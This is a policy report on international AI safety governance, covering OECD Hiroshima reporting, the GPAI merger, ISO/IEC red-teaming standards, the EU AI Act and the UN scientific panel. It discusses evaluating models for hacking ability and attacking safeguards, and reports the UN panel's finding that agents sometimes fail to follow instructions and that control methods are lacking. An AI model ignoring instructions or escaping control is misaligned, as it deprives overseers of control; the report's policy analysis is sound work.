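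The scheme has had more trouble keeping participants. Nine of the 25 organisations that reported in 2025 had not reported again by the end of November 2026, more than 12 months after their previous reports. They include Amazon and SoftBank, which had pledged in May to use version 2.0. Mistral AI, the French model developer, had made the same pledge and had not reported either.

The growth is also weak evidence about frontier AI, because only a handful of the reporting organisations build the most capable models, in which the Network's institutes specialise. The organisations that reported in 2026 include the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school in South Korea. The organisers intended this mix. In the OECD (2026) announcement of version 2.0, Deputy Secretary-General Yasushi Masaki said that the new process would "in particular support small and medium enterprises".

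The OECD's analysis of the first 20 reports, published in September 2025, found that many organisations described increasingly sophisticated ways of finding risks, including adversarial testing and the use of AI tools to study how models behave (OECD, 2025). It also found that large developers tended to have better systems for assessing risks to society as a whole, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). Smaller developers concentrated on specific risks and shared information directly in contracts with clients.

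These findings come from what companies wrote about themselves. Large developers describe more advanced testing, which may be because they do more of it or because they have more staff to write reports. Participants also told the OECD that reporting had brought internal benefits, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. That is plausible, since several departments have to agree on the answers, and it would help companies even if no outsider read them. However, outsiders still have no way to tell whether a company that writes a careful report also tests its systems carefully.

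### The missing technical detail

Before the Network's first meeting in 2024, CSIS argued that the code tells developers to identify, evaluate and mitigate risks but gives little guidance on how. The G7 calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" systems without giving either word a technical definition. CSIS acknowledged that the OECD was already working on more specific language, but thought the testing tools that the Network's members might develop together would greatly help this work.

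CSIS proposed a common measuring scale on which each government could choose its own safety limit, according to the risk it was willing to accept, as governments do with cars and aircraft. This would leave room for national differences, so the G7 could not justify the code's vagueness by saying it was meant to do the same.

The OECD's reporting framework has filled part of the gap since then. The first version, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, required companies to describe how they tested whether a system was fit to move beyond development. The second, *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, goes further by requiring them to say how they define the thresholds at which a severe risk becomes unreasonable unless they reduce it. They must also describe who decides on release and what evidence that person needs. But the questions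 on testing are about methods and decision rules, so a company can answer all of them without giving any test results.

Version 2.0 of the form also requires a company that reports on its testing to say, yes or no, whether "any national AI safety / security institutes of the AISI network" are involved. It lists institutes as possible partners in reducing risks with wide social effects, and national AI institutes as possible partners in testing under-represented languages.

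This is a small step. The OECD still uses the Network's old name and gives the institutes nothing to do. A company can truthfully answer "yes" whether an institute spent two months on its newest model or two days on an old one, and the answer doesn't show what the institute found.

CSIS was right about the gap, but the Network can fill less of it today than CSIS hoped because the Network's first guidance does not cover attacks on safeguards or other tests directly relevant to misuse.

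### A worked example: help with hacking

Under Action 1, developers should test for offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The matching question in version 2.0 is which practices an organisation uses to identify and evaluate vulnerabilities, incidents, emerging risks and misuse. A company might tick "internal red teaming", "independent third-party red teaming" and "internal benchmarks", then answer "yes" to the question about institutes. Nobody could prove these answers false unless the company had done no testing at all.

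A checkable version of the question might read, "For the most capable model you released this year, what level of hacking ability would have made you delay release or add safeguards, how did you test for it, and what did you find?"

Suppose the company had decided before testing to add safeguards if the model could complete 40% of a set of realistic hacking tasks without human help. (The figures are illustrative.) It tests the model on 50 tasks that it did not use to prepare the test, and the model completes 14, or 28%. The company reports that the model is below the limit.

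With 50 tasks, the model's true rate could plausibly be from about 17% to 42%, so the company can't rule out that the model has already crossed the limit. If it uses 200 tasks and the model completes 56, the rate is still 28%, but the plausible range narrows to about 22% to 35%. That is good evidence for the company's claim, at least for the way it ran the test.

An institute could then run the same 200 tasks with better tools and more attempts. If the model completed 90 of them, or 45%, the company's conclusion would no longer hold, even though its reported numbers were accurate. Outside testers are therefore useful even when the company is honest.

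| Part of the answer | Evidence that would make it checkable | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| "We have a limit for dangerous hacking ability" | The limit, the reasons for it, and proof that the company set it before the test | OECD staff can see that it exists; an institute can judge whether it is sensible |
| "We tested the model" | The exact model version, tools, number of attempts, and whether safeguards were on | An institute with access to the model |
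| "The result was below the limit" | The score, its margin of error and the test logs | An institute that repeats all or part of the test |
| "An institute was involved" | The institute's name, the dates, the kind of access, and whether it agreed with the conclusion | OECD staff, by asking the institute |

The last row would take the least work to add, because the OECD would only need to replace a yes-or-no answer with four facts. The other rows require technical staff, and the Network's members would first have to agree on how to test a model with its safeguards on. A company might reasonably release a model whose hacking ability is above the limit if its safeguards blocked nearly all harmful requests. An institute would then need to attack the safeguards as well as measure the model's ability.

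### Why companies and institutes might refuse

Companies can leave a voluntary scheme if it requires too much of them, and they would lose only a listing that the OECD says is not an endorsement. The G7 and the OECD seem to worry about this, since they made version 2.0 easier to complete. Even so, nine organisations had not returned. Losing the developers whose test results matter most would do the most damage.

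The OECD could limit this danger by putting the harder questions only to developers of the most capable models, since version 2.0 already sorts companies by role. The school and the transport operator would then be exempt. Developers that follow action 3 should already be publishing details of their evaluations, so the extra work for them would be modest. The OECD could also make the evidence optional at first and mark the reports that an institute had confirmed. This would give companies a reason to seek confirmation, and those that did not want it could stay. But readers would learn nothing new about companies whose reports were not confirmed.

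CSIS warned that institutes could face legal limits on sharing sensitive information about models. The OECD's *AI Safety Institutes*, a guest article that gives its authors' own views, explains that information about a model's abilities is often commercially sensitive and may affect national security. The institutes also work under different laws. The EU AI Office, for example, is legally guaranteed access to models, while others depend on what companies agree to. A company might hesitate to let an institute share its results with nine partners when one of them enforces the EU AI Act.

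Confidential test logs don't belong in the OECD's public form, because the OECD publishes every answer in full and tells companies not to include confidential information. But under the pilot rules, the OECD may also request supporting information that it doesn't publish. The rules could let a company send its test logs to an institute instead, which would tell the OECD only whether the logs supported the published answer. The public would get a short confirmation without the confidential details.

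Even this would leave a selection problem, because companies that can decide after a test whether the institute may report on it will tend to agree when the result is good. The OECD would therefore need each company to consent before the test and to accept that the report will mention it whatever the outcome. Some companies would refuse, and an institute that depends on their goodwill for access could hardly insist.

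### Expert groups and incident reports

The OECD draws much of its knowledge of AI from groups of experts in government, business, universities and civil society. These groups mainly produce definitions, classifications and policy advice. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) noted that the OECD had formed one such group to develop a framework for reporting AI incidents. The OECD distinguishes an incident, in which an AI system contributes to harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to harm.

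The OECD also runs a public monitor that collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. At the India AI Impact Summit in 2026, Secretary-General Mathias Cormann said that the monthly average had risen from 92 in 2022 to 324 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. The increase may reflect more harm, but people also used AI far more in 2025 than in 2022, and journalists wrote about it far more. A count based on news reports also misses failures that companies found but did not disclose.

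The Network could easily have duplicated this work. According to the OECD's guest article on the institutes, one of the Network's aims in 2024 was to monitor AI safety incidents around the world. Since then its members have published tests and guidance, while the OECD has collected the incidents. It would make sense to keep this division of work, because collecting and classifying news reports doesn't require people who can run a frontier model.

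Finding out why a system failed requires the institutes. Suppose the OECD's monitor shows several cases in which AI agents sent passwords to the wrong people. An institute could build a similar task, run it on models from different developers, and see whether the fault was limited to one product or common to all of them. The members' joint agent test already included tasks of this kind. The OECD would need to choose a few serious cases a year, since the institutes could not investigate 324 a month.

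*Safer together*, another guest article published by the OECD, from the research organisation The Future Society, also recommended that the Network and the OECD cooperate on incidents and on monitoring the Hiroshima code. It suggested that they jointly assess AI risks each year, too. This last idea is now less compelling than the others, because the UN's scientific panel publishes assessments and another series would need many of the same experts.

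The two bodies' work on testing tools also overlaps. The OECD keeps a catalogue of tools and metrics for trustworthy AI, and in version 2.0 companies can refer to its tools or propose new ones. The OECD has also called for more open-source tools to add. But a small company can't tell from a catalogue entry whether a tool suits its purpose. Britain's institute has built a testing toolkit called Inspect, and Singapore has one called Project Moonshot. The institutes could add short notes on what these and similar tools measure well and where their results are misleading. This would take little staff time and involve no confidential information.

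### GPAI: a partnership that joined the OECD

GPAI also began in the G7. Canada and France developed the idea during their presidencies, at first as an "international panel on AI" modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments. By the time GPAI launched in 2020 with 15 members, it had moved away from that model. Kerry and colleagues describe working groups in which experts and governments tried to put the OECD's AI Principles into practice.

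The groups covered responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. Support centres in Montreal and Paris, and later Tokyo, helped the experts run their projects, and the OECD hosted the secretariat. The Montreal centre, CEIMIA, still supports GPAI. GPAI aims to bridge the gap between theory and practice in responsible AI through research and applied projects that bring together people from universities, companies and civil society (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*).

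GPAI grew to 29 members, but its design meant that governments were in effect supporting two sets of meetings, GPAI's and the OECD's, on much the same subject. GPAI existed to carry out the OECD's principles, its secretariat was at the OECD, and many of its governments and experts also took part in the OECD's own AI work.

GPAI had also lost the role that would have set it apart, which was regularly reviewing the science of AI. It ran projects instead, and when governments later wanted a scientific review, they created new bodies to write one. GPAI also didn't become the G7's main partner on generative AI. In the 2023 code, the G7 leaders promised to consult both the OECD and GPAI about monitoring, but a year later they asked the OECD, which already had the permanent staff and the data, to do the work.

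In 2024 the OECD and GPAI formed what they call an integrated partnership, with 44 participating governments. The clearest gain was in membership, because GPAI members outside the OECD gained a place in the OECD's AI work and the OECD gained easier access to some governments. Governments also now have one programme to follow instead of two. It includes the Hiroshima reporting framework, studies of AI agents, and a policy toolkit that the OECD is developing with countries inside and outside GPAI.

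GPAI gave up some of its independence in exchange. Its experts once had their own programme, but their projects now share one with the OECD's policy analysis and data collection. The support centres have survived, but they do not rely only on the partnership. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, paid for the report by Faveri and colleagues on how governments and standards bodies should align their AI rules. Faveri and colleagues declare no conflict of interest, but a centre that needs such funding has less freedom to choose its subjects than one with a secure public budget.

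The merger was relatively easy because GPAI and the OECD already shared a secretariat, a set of principles and many members, and GPAI's experts worked mostly on material they could publish. The Network has no such ties to the OECD, and some of its members test unreleased models under confidential agreements with developers. If the Network joined a partnership of 44 governments, it would have to keep information about those tests from most of its new partners.

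## ISO and formal standards: from shared guidance to a published standard

The Network's guidance of July 2026 is advice from ten public bodies, which anyone may ignore. A formal standard is also voluntary, but lawmakers can refer to it, buyers can write it into contracts and auditors can check a company against it. Turning the Network's methods into ISO standards would give them more weight, but it would take years, and the final wording would depend on committees in which the institutes have no special position.

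### From proposal to publication

In 2017, ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set up a subcommittee for AI, SC 42, under their joint committee on information technology. *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (2025) describes SC 42 as the primary body for AI standardisation. Each country takes part through one national standards body. The US body, the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), also provides SC 42's secretariat. Fort (2024), in *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards*, counted 39 participating members, which vote, and 26 observers. The EU is not a member.

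Working groups of experts write the drafts. National bodies nominate most of these experts, many of whom work for companies. The experts are supposed to give their own technical opinion, not their country's position.

A new common rulebook for the two organisations came into force on 5 October 2026. Under these rules, ISO/IEC (2026) take an ordinary international standard through six stages:

1. **Proposal.** A national body, or another organisation with the right to do so, proposes the project. Members normally have 12 weeks to vote. Two-thirds of the participating members voting must agree, and in a committee as large as SC 42 at least five must promise experts.
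2. **Preparation.** A working group writes a draft until its experts agree. This stage has no fixed length.
3. **Committee.** National bodies comment on the draft for 8 to 16 weeks. The chair can skip this stage if the experts already agree.
4. **Enquiry.** National bodies vote for 12 weeks. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating members voting support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
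5. **Approval.** National bodies vote for six weeks on a final draft, with the same majorities. This vote is unnecessary if the enquiry draft passed and needs no technical changes.
6. **Publication.** This follows within six weeks.

The usual voting and comment periods add up to only 38 weeks. Drafting, meetings and answering comments take up the rest of the time. A training chart by Standard Norge, the Norwegian standards body, put the whole process at between nine and 36 months under the older rules.

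ISO and the IEC now automatically cancel any project that fails to reach the approval stage within 36 months, although an international standard can get one extension of up to a year. They don't count time that laboratories spend comparing results while a document is in development. This exception could suit the Network, because its joint tests are such comparisons.

Two other types of document are quicker to publish. A technical specification is for subjects that are still developing, and it needs a single eight-week vote with a two-thirds majority once the draft is ready. A publicly available specification is for urgent needs and requires only a simple majority. ISO can also adopt an outside organisation's published document as a publicly available specification. These specifications expire after six years at most unless the committee converts them into another type of document.

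### SC 42's work on management and testing

SC 42's best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which sets requirements for an AI management system. An organisation that follows it adopts policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses its risks and reviews whether its measures work. An auditor can then certify the organisation, but the certificate covers how it manages AI, so a developer can hold one without achieving any particular result in a safety test. SC 42 has also published ISO/IEC 23894, which gives guidance on risk management, and ISO/IEC 42005, which gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society.

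A newer series, numbered 42119, covers testing, the Network's subject. In August 2025, an overview of how to test AI systems was in the last stage before publication, according to the listing for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (2025).

Part 7 covers red teaming. Its scope includes definitions, ways of identifying risks and attacks, and methods for planning and carrying out an exercise, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, a listing by the Serbian standards body ISS. The project began on 15 April 2025. In August 2026, *Artificial intelligence*, by the German standards body DIN, still listed it as an approved work item, the first status after acceptance. If the new time limit runs from the start of the project, SC 42 has until April 2028 to put a draft to a vote. It could not get an extension, because Part 7 is a technical specification.

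Singapore, a Network member, proposed Part 8. Indiplomacy (2026) reported that it was announced on 20 April 2026, at the start of an SC 42 meeting in Singapore with more than 250 experts from over 35 countries. Part 8 covers generative AI systems that take a written prompt and return text. According to ISO's project page, it deals with red teaming, the interpretation of results and good practice in documentation. By June a working group had prepared a draft.

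Part 8 is the SC 42 document closest to the Network's work. It builds on Part 7, the red-teaming document, which is also unfinished, so a delay to Part 7 could delay Part 8.

### One practice on its way to a standard

How evaluators report capability elicitation is a good candidate for standardisation. The Network's members have seen in their own tests how much prompting effort can change a score, and they agree that evaluators should record that effort. A requirement might read, "The evaluator shall state whether the result represents the system's best performance or its performance in ordinary use, and shall report the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget."

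Suppose a national body proposes this as a separate international standard in January 2027. The later dates are illustrative, but they follow the voting periods in the new rules and allow a year for the first draft.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The Network's pilot shows that differences in prompting change scores on a reading test |
| February 2026 | Members agree that evaluators should match their settings to the purpose of the test |
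| July 2026 | Members publish guidance that covers capability elicitation |
| January to April 2027 | National bodies vote on the proposal |
| April 2028 | The working group finishes its draft |
| Summer 2028 | National bodies comment |
| December 2028 to February 2029 | National bodies vote on the enquiry draft |
| September to October 2029 | National bodies vote on the final draft |
| November 2029 | ISO and the IEC publish the standard |
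| End of 2034 | Latest date for the first review |

In this example, the practice takes 40 months to go from the Network's guidance to a published standard. Developers release new models much more often than that. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. A company that released only two major models a year would release six or seven in those 40 months.

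The working group would settle most of the content by April 2028, and nobody could make technical changes once the final draft went out in September 2029. From then on, the text could become outdated even if every national body supported it. A committee can start a revision at any time, but a revision goes through most of the same stages.

Evaluators will probably always need to say whether they measured best or ordinary performance, but a fixed list of required settings is more likely to go out of date. A list written for models that answer questions might include the temperature and the worked examples in the prompt. For an agent, the time limit, the permissions and the number of copies working together may matter more. An evaluator could then comply in full and still leave out the setting that most affected the score.

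The working group could avoid this by requiring evaluators to report every setting that materially affects the result. The Network could keep the detailed list of settings in its own guidance, which its members can update without an international vote.

### Ways into the committee

The simplest route is through national delegations. An institute advises its national standards body, which can nominate one of the institute's experts to a working group and propose new projects. Fort found in 2024 that SC 42 had worked largely without the institutes, although every country that had an institute at the time was already a participating member. Singapore's proposal shows how a Network country can start a project this way.

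Nobody speaks for the Network as a whole under this arrangement. Its members would have to persuade nine national bodies separately, while the EU AI Office would have to rely on the national bodies of EU countries.

The Network could instead apply for liaison status, which lets an outside organisation take part without a vote. The strongest form, category A, lets an organisation attend committee meetings, appoint experts to working groups and propose projects. But the applicant must be a legal entity with statutes, and its membership must be open worldwide or across a broad region. The Network is based on statements of intent and has ten members, so it would probably meet neither condition. Category B, which gives intergovernmental organisations access to documents, has the same conditions.

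Category C looks more realistic because it does not require a separate legal entity. It would let the Network join a single working group, such as the one drafting Part 8, but not propose or lead a project. Two-thirds of the SC 42 participating members who vote would have to approve the application. Before the vote, ISO/IEC would consult the national body of the country where the applicant has its headquarters, but the Network has no headquarters.

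Liaison representatives must also set aside national positions and speak for their organisation. The Network's members would therefore need to agree on a shared position on a draft before each important meeting, or their representative would have little to say.

A third route is to write a good draft before the formal process starts. NIST is trying this with its "zero drafts", a pilot project it launched in March 2025 (ANSI, 2025). NIST chooses a topic, publishes an outline, collects comments and revises the text in several rounds. It then submits the result as a proposal to a standards body, whose committee can still change it.

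NIST started the project because it had heard demands for both faster AI standards and a wider range of experts to help write them, which are hard to meet together. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* lists the sources of comments as email, listening sessions organised by outside groups, a working group on standards coordination and NIST's own AI consortium. Accepting comments by email lets people contribute even if they could never attend three years of ISO meetings.

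NIST released the first complete draft, on how to document AI models and datasets for the public, in July 2026, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial "Zero Draft" for AI Documentation* (2026). Reaching that point took NIST 16 months, and the formal process had not yet begun. The pilot will save time only if committee members don't repeat comments that NIST has already answered, and there is no evidence yet on whether they will.

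NIST's second zero draft, on testing and evaluation, was still only an outline at the end of July. NIST intends it as a general framework and does not plan to focus on specific methods, which the Network could cover instead. The ten members could write a short zero draft on capability elicitation from guidance they have already agreed on. Other countries might accept a text by ten governments more readily than one by the United States alone.

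The last option is for ISO and the IEC to adopt a finished document. A single adoption process has replaced two older procedures (ISO, 2026), and committees can use it to turn an outside document into an international standard if it fills a recognised gap. Adopting the document as a publicly available specification could be even quicker, because SC 42's chair can start the eight-week vote without a separate vote on the proposal.

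The Network's guidance is not ready to become a formal standard. It consists mainly of explanations and recommendations, while an auditor needs requirements that a company either meets or does not. Publishing through ISO could also restrict access. Fort points out that ISO and the IEC finance themselves partly by selling standards, most of which are behind a paywall. The Network promised countries at all levels of development access to its tools, so it should insist on keeping its own version free.

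For capability elicitation, the best first step is to work through Singapore's delegation on Part 8. The project already exists, its scope includes documentation, and its text can still be changed. If the Network's members wait for liaison status or a perfect draft, they may miss the stage when changes are easy.

### Legal effect in the European Union

Standards have the clearest legal effect under the EU AI Act. The European Commission can ask CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, to write a harmonised standard. Once the Commission lists the standard in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may comply in another way, but it then has to do more to prove that it meets those requirements.

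CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard, so a text from SC 42 may end up with legal effect in Europe. But not every international standard suits the EU AI Act. ISO/IEC 42001 is mainly about how an organisation manages its own risks and objectives, while the Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, so CEN and CENELEC began a separate standard on quality management.

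In 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring or medical devices, by April 2025. They missed the deadline. Companies were due to face legal duties from August 2026 without the documents meant to show them how to comply. The Commission proposed postponing the duties, citing the late standards among its reasons. The duties now apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

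A technical committee's slowness thus helped delay a law that elected politicians had passed. This gives companies that oppose a requirement a reason to prolong the argument over the standard. The Act partly guards against this by allowing the Commission to write its own common specifications when standards are late or inadequate. The Commission would then need technical experts, and some of the few who are available work in the Network's institutes.

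The EU regulates general-purpose models, the main subject of the Network's tests, differently from the high-risk systems for which it requested standards in 2023. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models with the AI Office, and it was published in July 2025. Until harmonised standards exist, developers can use the code to show that they comply. They can also refuse to sign it, as Meta did, and show compliance by other means.

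Developers that sign the code's chapter on safety and security already promise to test their most advanced models with state-of-the-art capability elicitation and to reduce the risk of underestimating what a model can do. The chapter does not set a number of attempts or a computing budget. The AI Office, which helped to write the Network's guidance, could use that guidance to judge what counts as state of the art. The practice could therefore gain legal force in Europe years before ISO publishes anything.

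International standards also matter outside Europe because, under the World Trade Organization's (WTO) agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments should normally base their technical rules on relevant international standards. The WTO's principles for such standards include openness, consensus and attention to developing countries. A document written by ten governments in a closed group would have difficulty meeting these principles, which is a practical reason to take it through ISO.

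### Three ways for institutes to cooperate

Fort considers which of three groups should write standards for frontier AI. She judges each by how quickly it could respond to new technology, how widely others would accept its work and how much technical expertise it would have.

| Group | Speed of response | Legitimacy | Expertise | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul signatories | High | Low | High | Testing, measurement and safety thresholds |
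| United States and China, possibly with the Seoul signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Processes that build trust, such as plans for responding to incidents |
| Globally inclusive, through SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Terminology and technical interfaces |

In the first model, institutes from the countries that signed the Seoul statement would set common standards for themselves through the Network. Fort expects a small group of like-minded governments to work quickly and revise its standards regularly. Other countries might copy them because they respect the institutes, which she calls "the AISI effect". But she warns that China and others could reject standards from a group of mostly rich countries, and that established standards bodies could resent the competition. Most institutes would also need a wider mandate and more staff.

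The second model would add China or consist only of American and Chinese institutions. Both countries have strong technical experts and long experience in standards committees. An agreement between them would probably influence everyone else and could reduce the competitive pressure to cut corners. But the talks would probably take place behind closed doors, without companies, civil society or most of the world. Fort also sees American suspicion of China's role in standards as the main obstacle. The obstacle remains: in March 2026, NIST (2026) listed tracking strategic competition with China among the American institute's priorities.

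In the third model, the institutes would advise their national bodies and send experts to SC 42. Fort considers this the easiest model to put into practice, because the committee and its rules already exist. The committee also includes countries such as Brazil, India and Saudi Arabia. The model's weakness is that it is slow, and Fort worries that general standards organisations know too little about frontier AI.

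The low mark for expertise seems too harsh. The working groups draw on experts from companies and universities, even though a national body may have few AI specialists of its own, and SC 42's meeting in Singapore brought together more than 250 experts. The committee mainly lacks experts like those at the institutes, who have tested the most capable models and do not work for their developers.

Fort treats the models as compatible, since standards from the first could later go to SC 42 for wider approval. Capability elicitation would follow roughly this path. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) restates the trade-off that institutes could work faster than ISO and the IEC but might have less legitimacy. The Network's record only modestly supports the claim about speed. Its first guidance took 20 months and covered a narrow subject, and a technical specification could take about as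 long.

### Objections to an institute-led process

The case for letting institutes lead is strongest where a standard depends on experience with frontier models. The institutes have run the tests, found errors in each other's methods and learned which details a report needs. They can also publish a first text without waiting for dozens of countries to vote.

Standards committees, by contrast, depend heavily on industry. Large developers can pay specialists to attend meetings for years, while a university or charity may struggle to send anyone. Those specialists may favour requirements that their employers already meet. Institute staff could counter this by representing the public interest, as Fort proposes, but they are not fully independent either, because several institutes need the same developers' goodwill to obtain models. Companies must also stay involved, since they know how their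 systems work and will have to apply the standard. The rules allow a committee to limit how many experts each member appoints to a working group, which would at least prevent one delegation from making up most of the group.

States also use standards to pursue their own interests. Fort reports American concern that China has tried to manipulate international organisations and has promoted favourable standards through its Belt and Road investment programme. The American institute's national mission includes shaping the international environment to support the adoption of US AI. A text drafted by institutes could therefore present government preferences to a technical committee as science.

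ISO's voting rules limit this danger. If all 39 participating members voted and no observer did, a draft would need 26 votes in favour, and ten votes against would block it. The Network's nine countries could not pass a draft alone and would be one vote short of blocking one. The rules protect less well against influence at the drafting stage, when a few active experts may write most of the text. That makes it important to publish early drafts with the contributors' names and an explanation of how they dealt with comments.

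The Network's narrow membership is harder to defend. If the Network handed SC 42 a finished document, countries outside it would have to either accept someone else's work or cause a delay. They would have good reason to object if the tests did not suit their languages or the way people there use AI. The Network's multilingual exercise showed how easily a translated test can lose its meaning. Members could address much of this objection by inviting outside countries to comment on the document before submitting it, and by asking several to co-sponsor it. These steps would reduce the speed that makes an institute-led process attractive.

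The most serious objection is that the science may not be ready. A formal standard can lock in a weak method, and a certificate based on it can make a dangerous system look safe. The Network's members still disagree on whether every evaluation needs a risk model, so Fort's suggestion that the Seoul signatories set common safety thresholds looks premature. Governments may also reasonably accept different levels of risk, and nobody has shown that a given score on a hacking test corresponds to a given chance of harm.

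Companies and governments are already making decisions based on tests, so SC 42 should not necessarily wait for the science to settle. ISO and the IEC allow technical specifications for subjects still in development, and publicly available specifications have an expiry date. SC 42 can also standardise how a test is reported before it standardises the test itself. In the Network's pilot, requiring each team to report its prompt for the reading test would have helped readers understand the range of results, which a standard imposing a single prompt would have hidden.

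## The United Nations: a scientific panel and a dialogue open to all states

Unlike the Network, the UN gives every state a seat. But it runs no institute that tests frontier models, and its members disagree on whether it should deal with AI governance at all. In 2025 it set up a panel of scientists to review the evidence on AI and a yearly meeting where governments discuss how to govern it.

### From an advisory report to two new bodies

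The idea for the panel came from Secretary-General António Guterres's advisory body on AI. In September 2024, its 39 members made seven recommendations, including the creation of an international scientific panel on AI, according to CNews' *Китай попытался перехватить контроль над ИИ у США* (2026). World leaders took up the idea the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation, but left the details of the panel and the Dialogue to later talks.

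Spain and Costa Rica led those talks, which took eleven months. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created both bodies in resolution 79/325. It adopted the resolution by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, so no state forced a vote.

The panel has a narrower job than the advisory body had. At the panel's first meeting, Guterres told members that their work was scientific, whereas the advisory body's had been policy-oriented (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*).

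### How the panel works

More than 2,600 people were candidates for the panel's 40 places. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *New AI panel to give insights on opportunities, risks and impacts* (2026). Guterres then recommended 40 names to the General Assembly, which voted on 12 February 2026.

The General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to two, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The members serve until February 2029 in a personal capacity and do not represent their governments. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa co-chair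 the panel.

The panel publishes one report a year and shorter briefs on emerging subjects. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), these publications cover only non-military AI and must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The panel may therefore report that a safeguard often fails in tests, but it may not tell governments to require a better one. It analyses existing research, so it depends on others to do the testing.

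Leaving out military uses creates a gap, because the same technology has civilian and military uses. Guterres said in Geneva that models and chips developed for civilian use had already reached the battlefield (Donmez, 2026, *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*).

UN staff organise the panel's work and give other support on request. They do not direct its research, and the panel does not need the UN's approval for its findings. By contrast, governments approve the summaries of the IPCC's climate reports line by line. That takes time, but a government can't easily dismiss a text it has approved. The AI panel can publish faster, but governments can ignore its findings more easily. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who formerly negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, calls the balance between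 scientific credibility and political legitimacy fragile.

The panel must present its findings at every Dialogue, according to *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. Governments can discuss the findings there, but they don't have to accept or act on them.

### The first assessment

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met on 3 March 2026 and published its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July. The report covers seven subjects, ranging from AI science and the economy to human rights, child safety and the management of AI. Its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities.

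The findings on agents are the most relevant to the Network's work. The panel expects agents to soon complete tasks that now take human programmers days or weeks, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*. The panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and growing evidence of cases in which they had not. Reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking.

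The panel also reported that countries have unequal means to build AI. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. The Network's nine members besides the United States share the remaining 10% with the rest of the world.

Governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well, but by the time the evidence is clear it may be too late to act. The panel calls this an evidence challenge, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio added that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. His statement gives no estimate of how likely such harm is, and a minister deciding whether to delay a particular model would need more specific evidence.

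Little of this can have surprised the institutes, but it was probably more useful to governments that have no institute. The co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for countries everywhere, according to Mila, the Quebec AI research institute that Bengio founded. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai says the panel's task is to record where scientists agree and where they differ. That can help the institutes too, because they can use a well-described disagreement to choose which test to run next.

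### The first Dialogue in Geneva

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, co-chaired by the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. More than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The Estonian co-chair, Rein Tammsaar, gave higher figures on the first day, of more than 4,000 participants and 170 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants. Even the lowest country count, 163, is more than twice the 75 UN members that had joined any of the seven initiatives in the advisory body's sample.

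The Dialogue's mandate is to discuss international cooperation and share lessons in order to support development and close digital divides, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* states that the Dialogue produces no binding decisions. The co-chairs wrote an 18-page summary as the formal outcome and released it on 8 September.

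The co-chairs saw four areas of emerging agreement, listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could do much for development if countries weigh its risks and build their own capacity as well as gaining access;
- unequal access to computing power, data and skills shapes which countries benefit;
- developers and governments must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life;
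- no government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

These are broad enough for almost any government to accept, and none of them deals with how to test an AI system. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) attributes this to the Dialogue's main strength, which is that every country takes part on formally equal terms. Equal participation gives the process legitimacy but makes it hard to agree on more than the minimum every country will accept.

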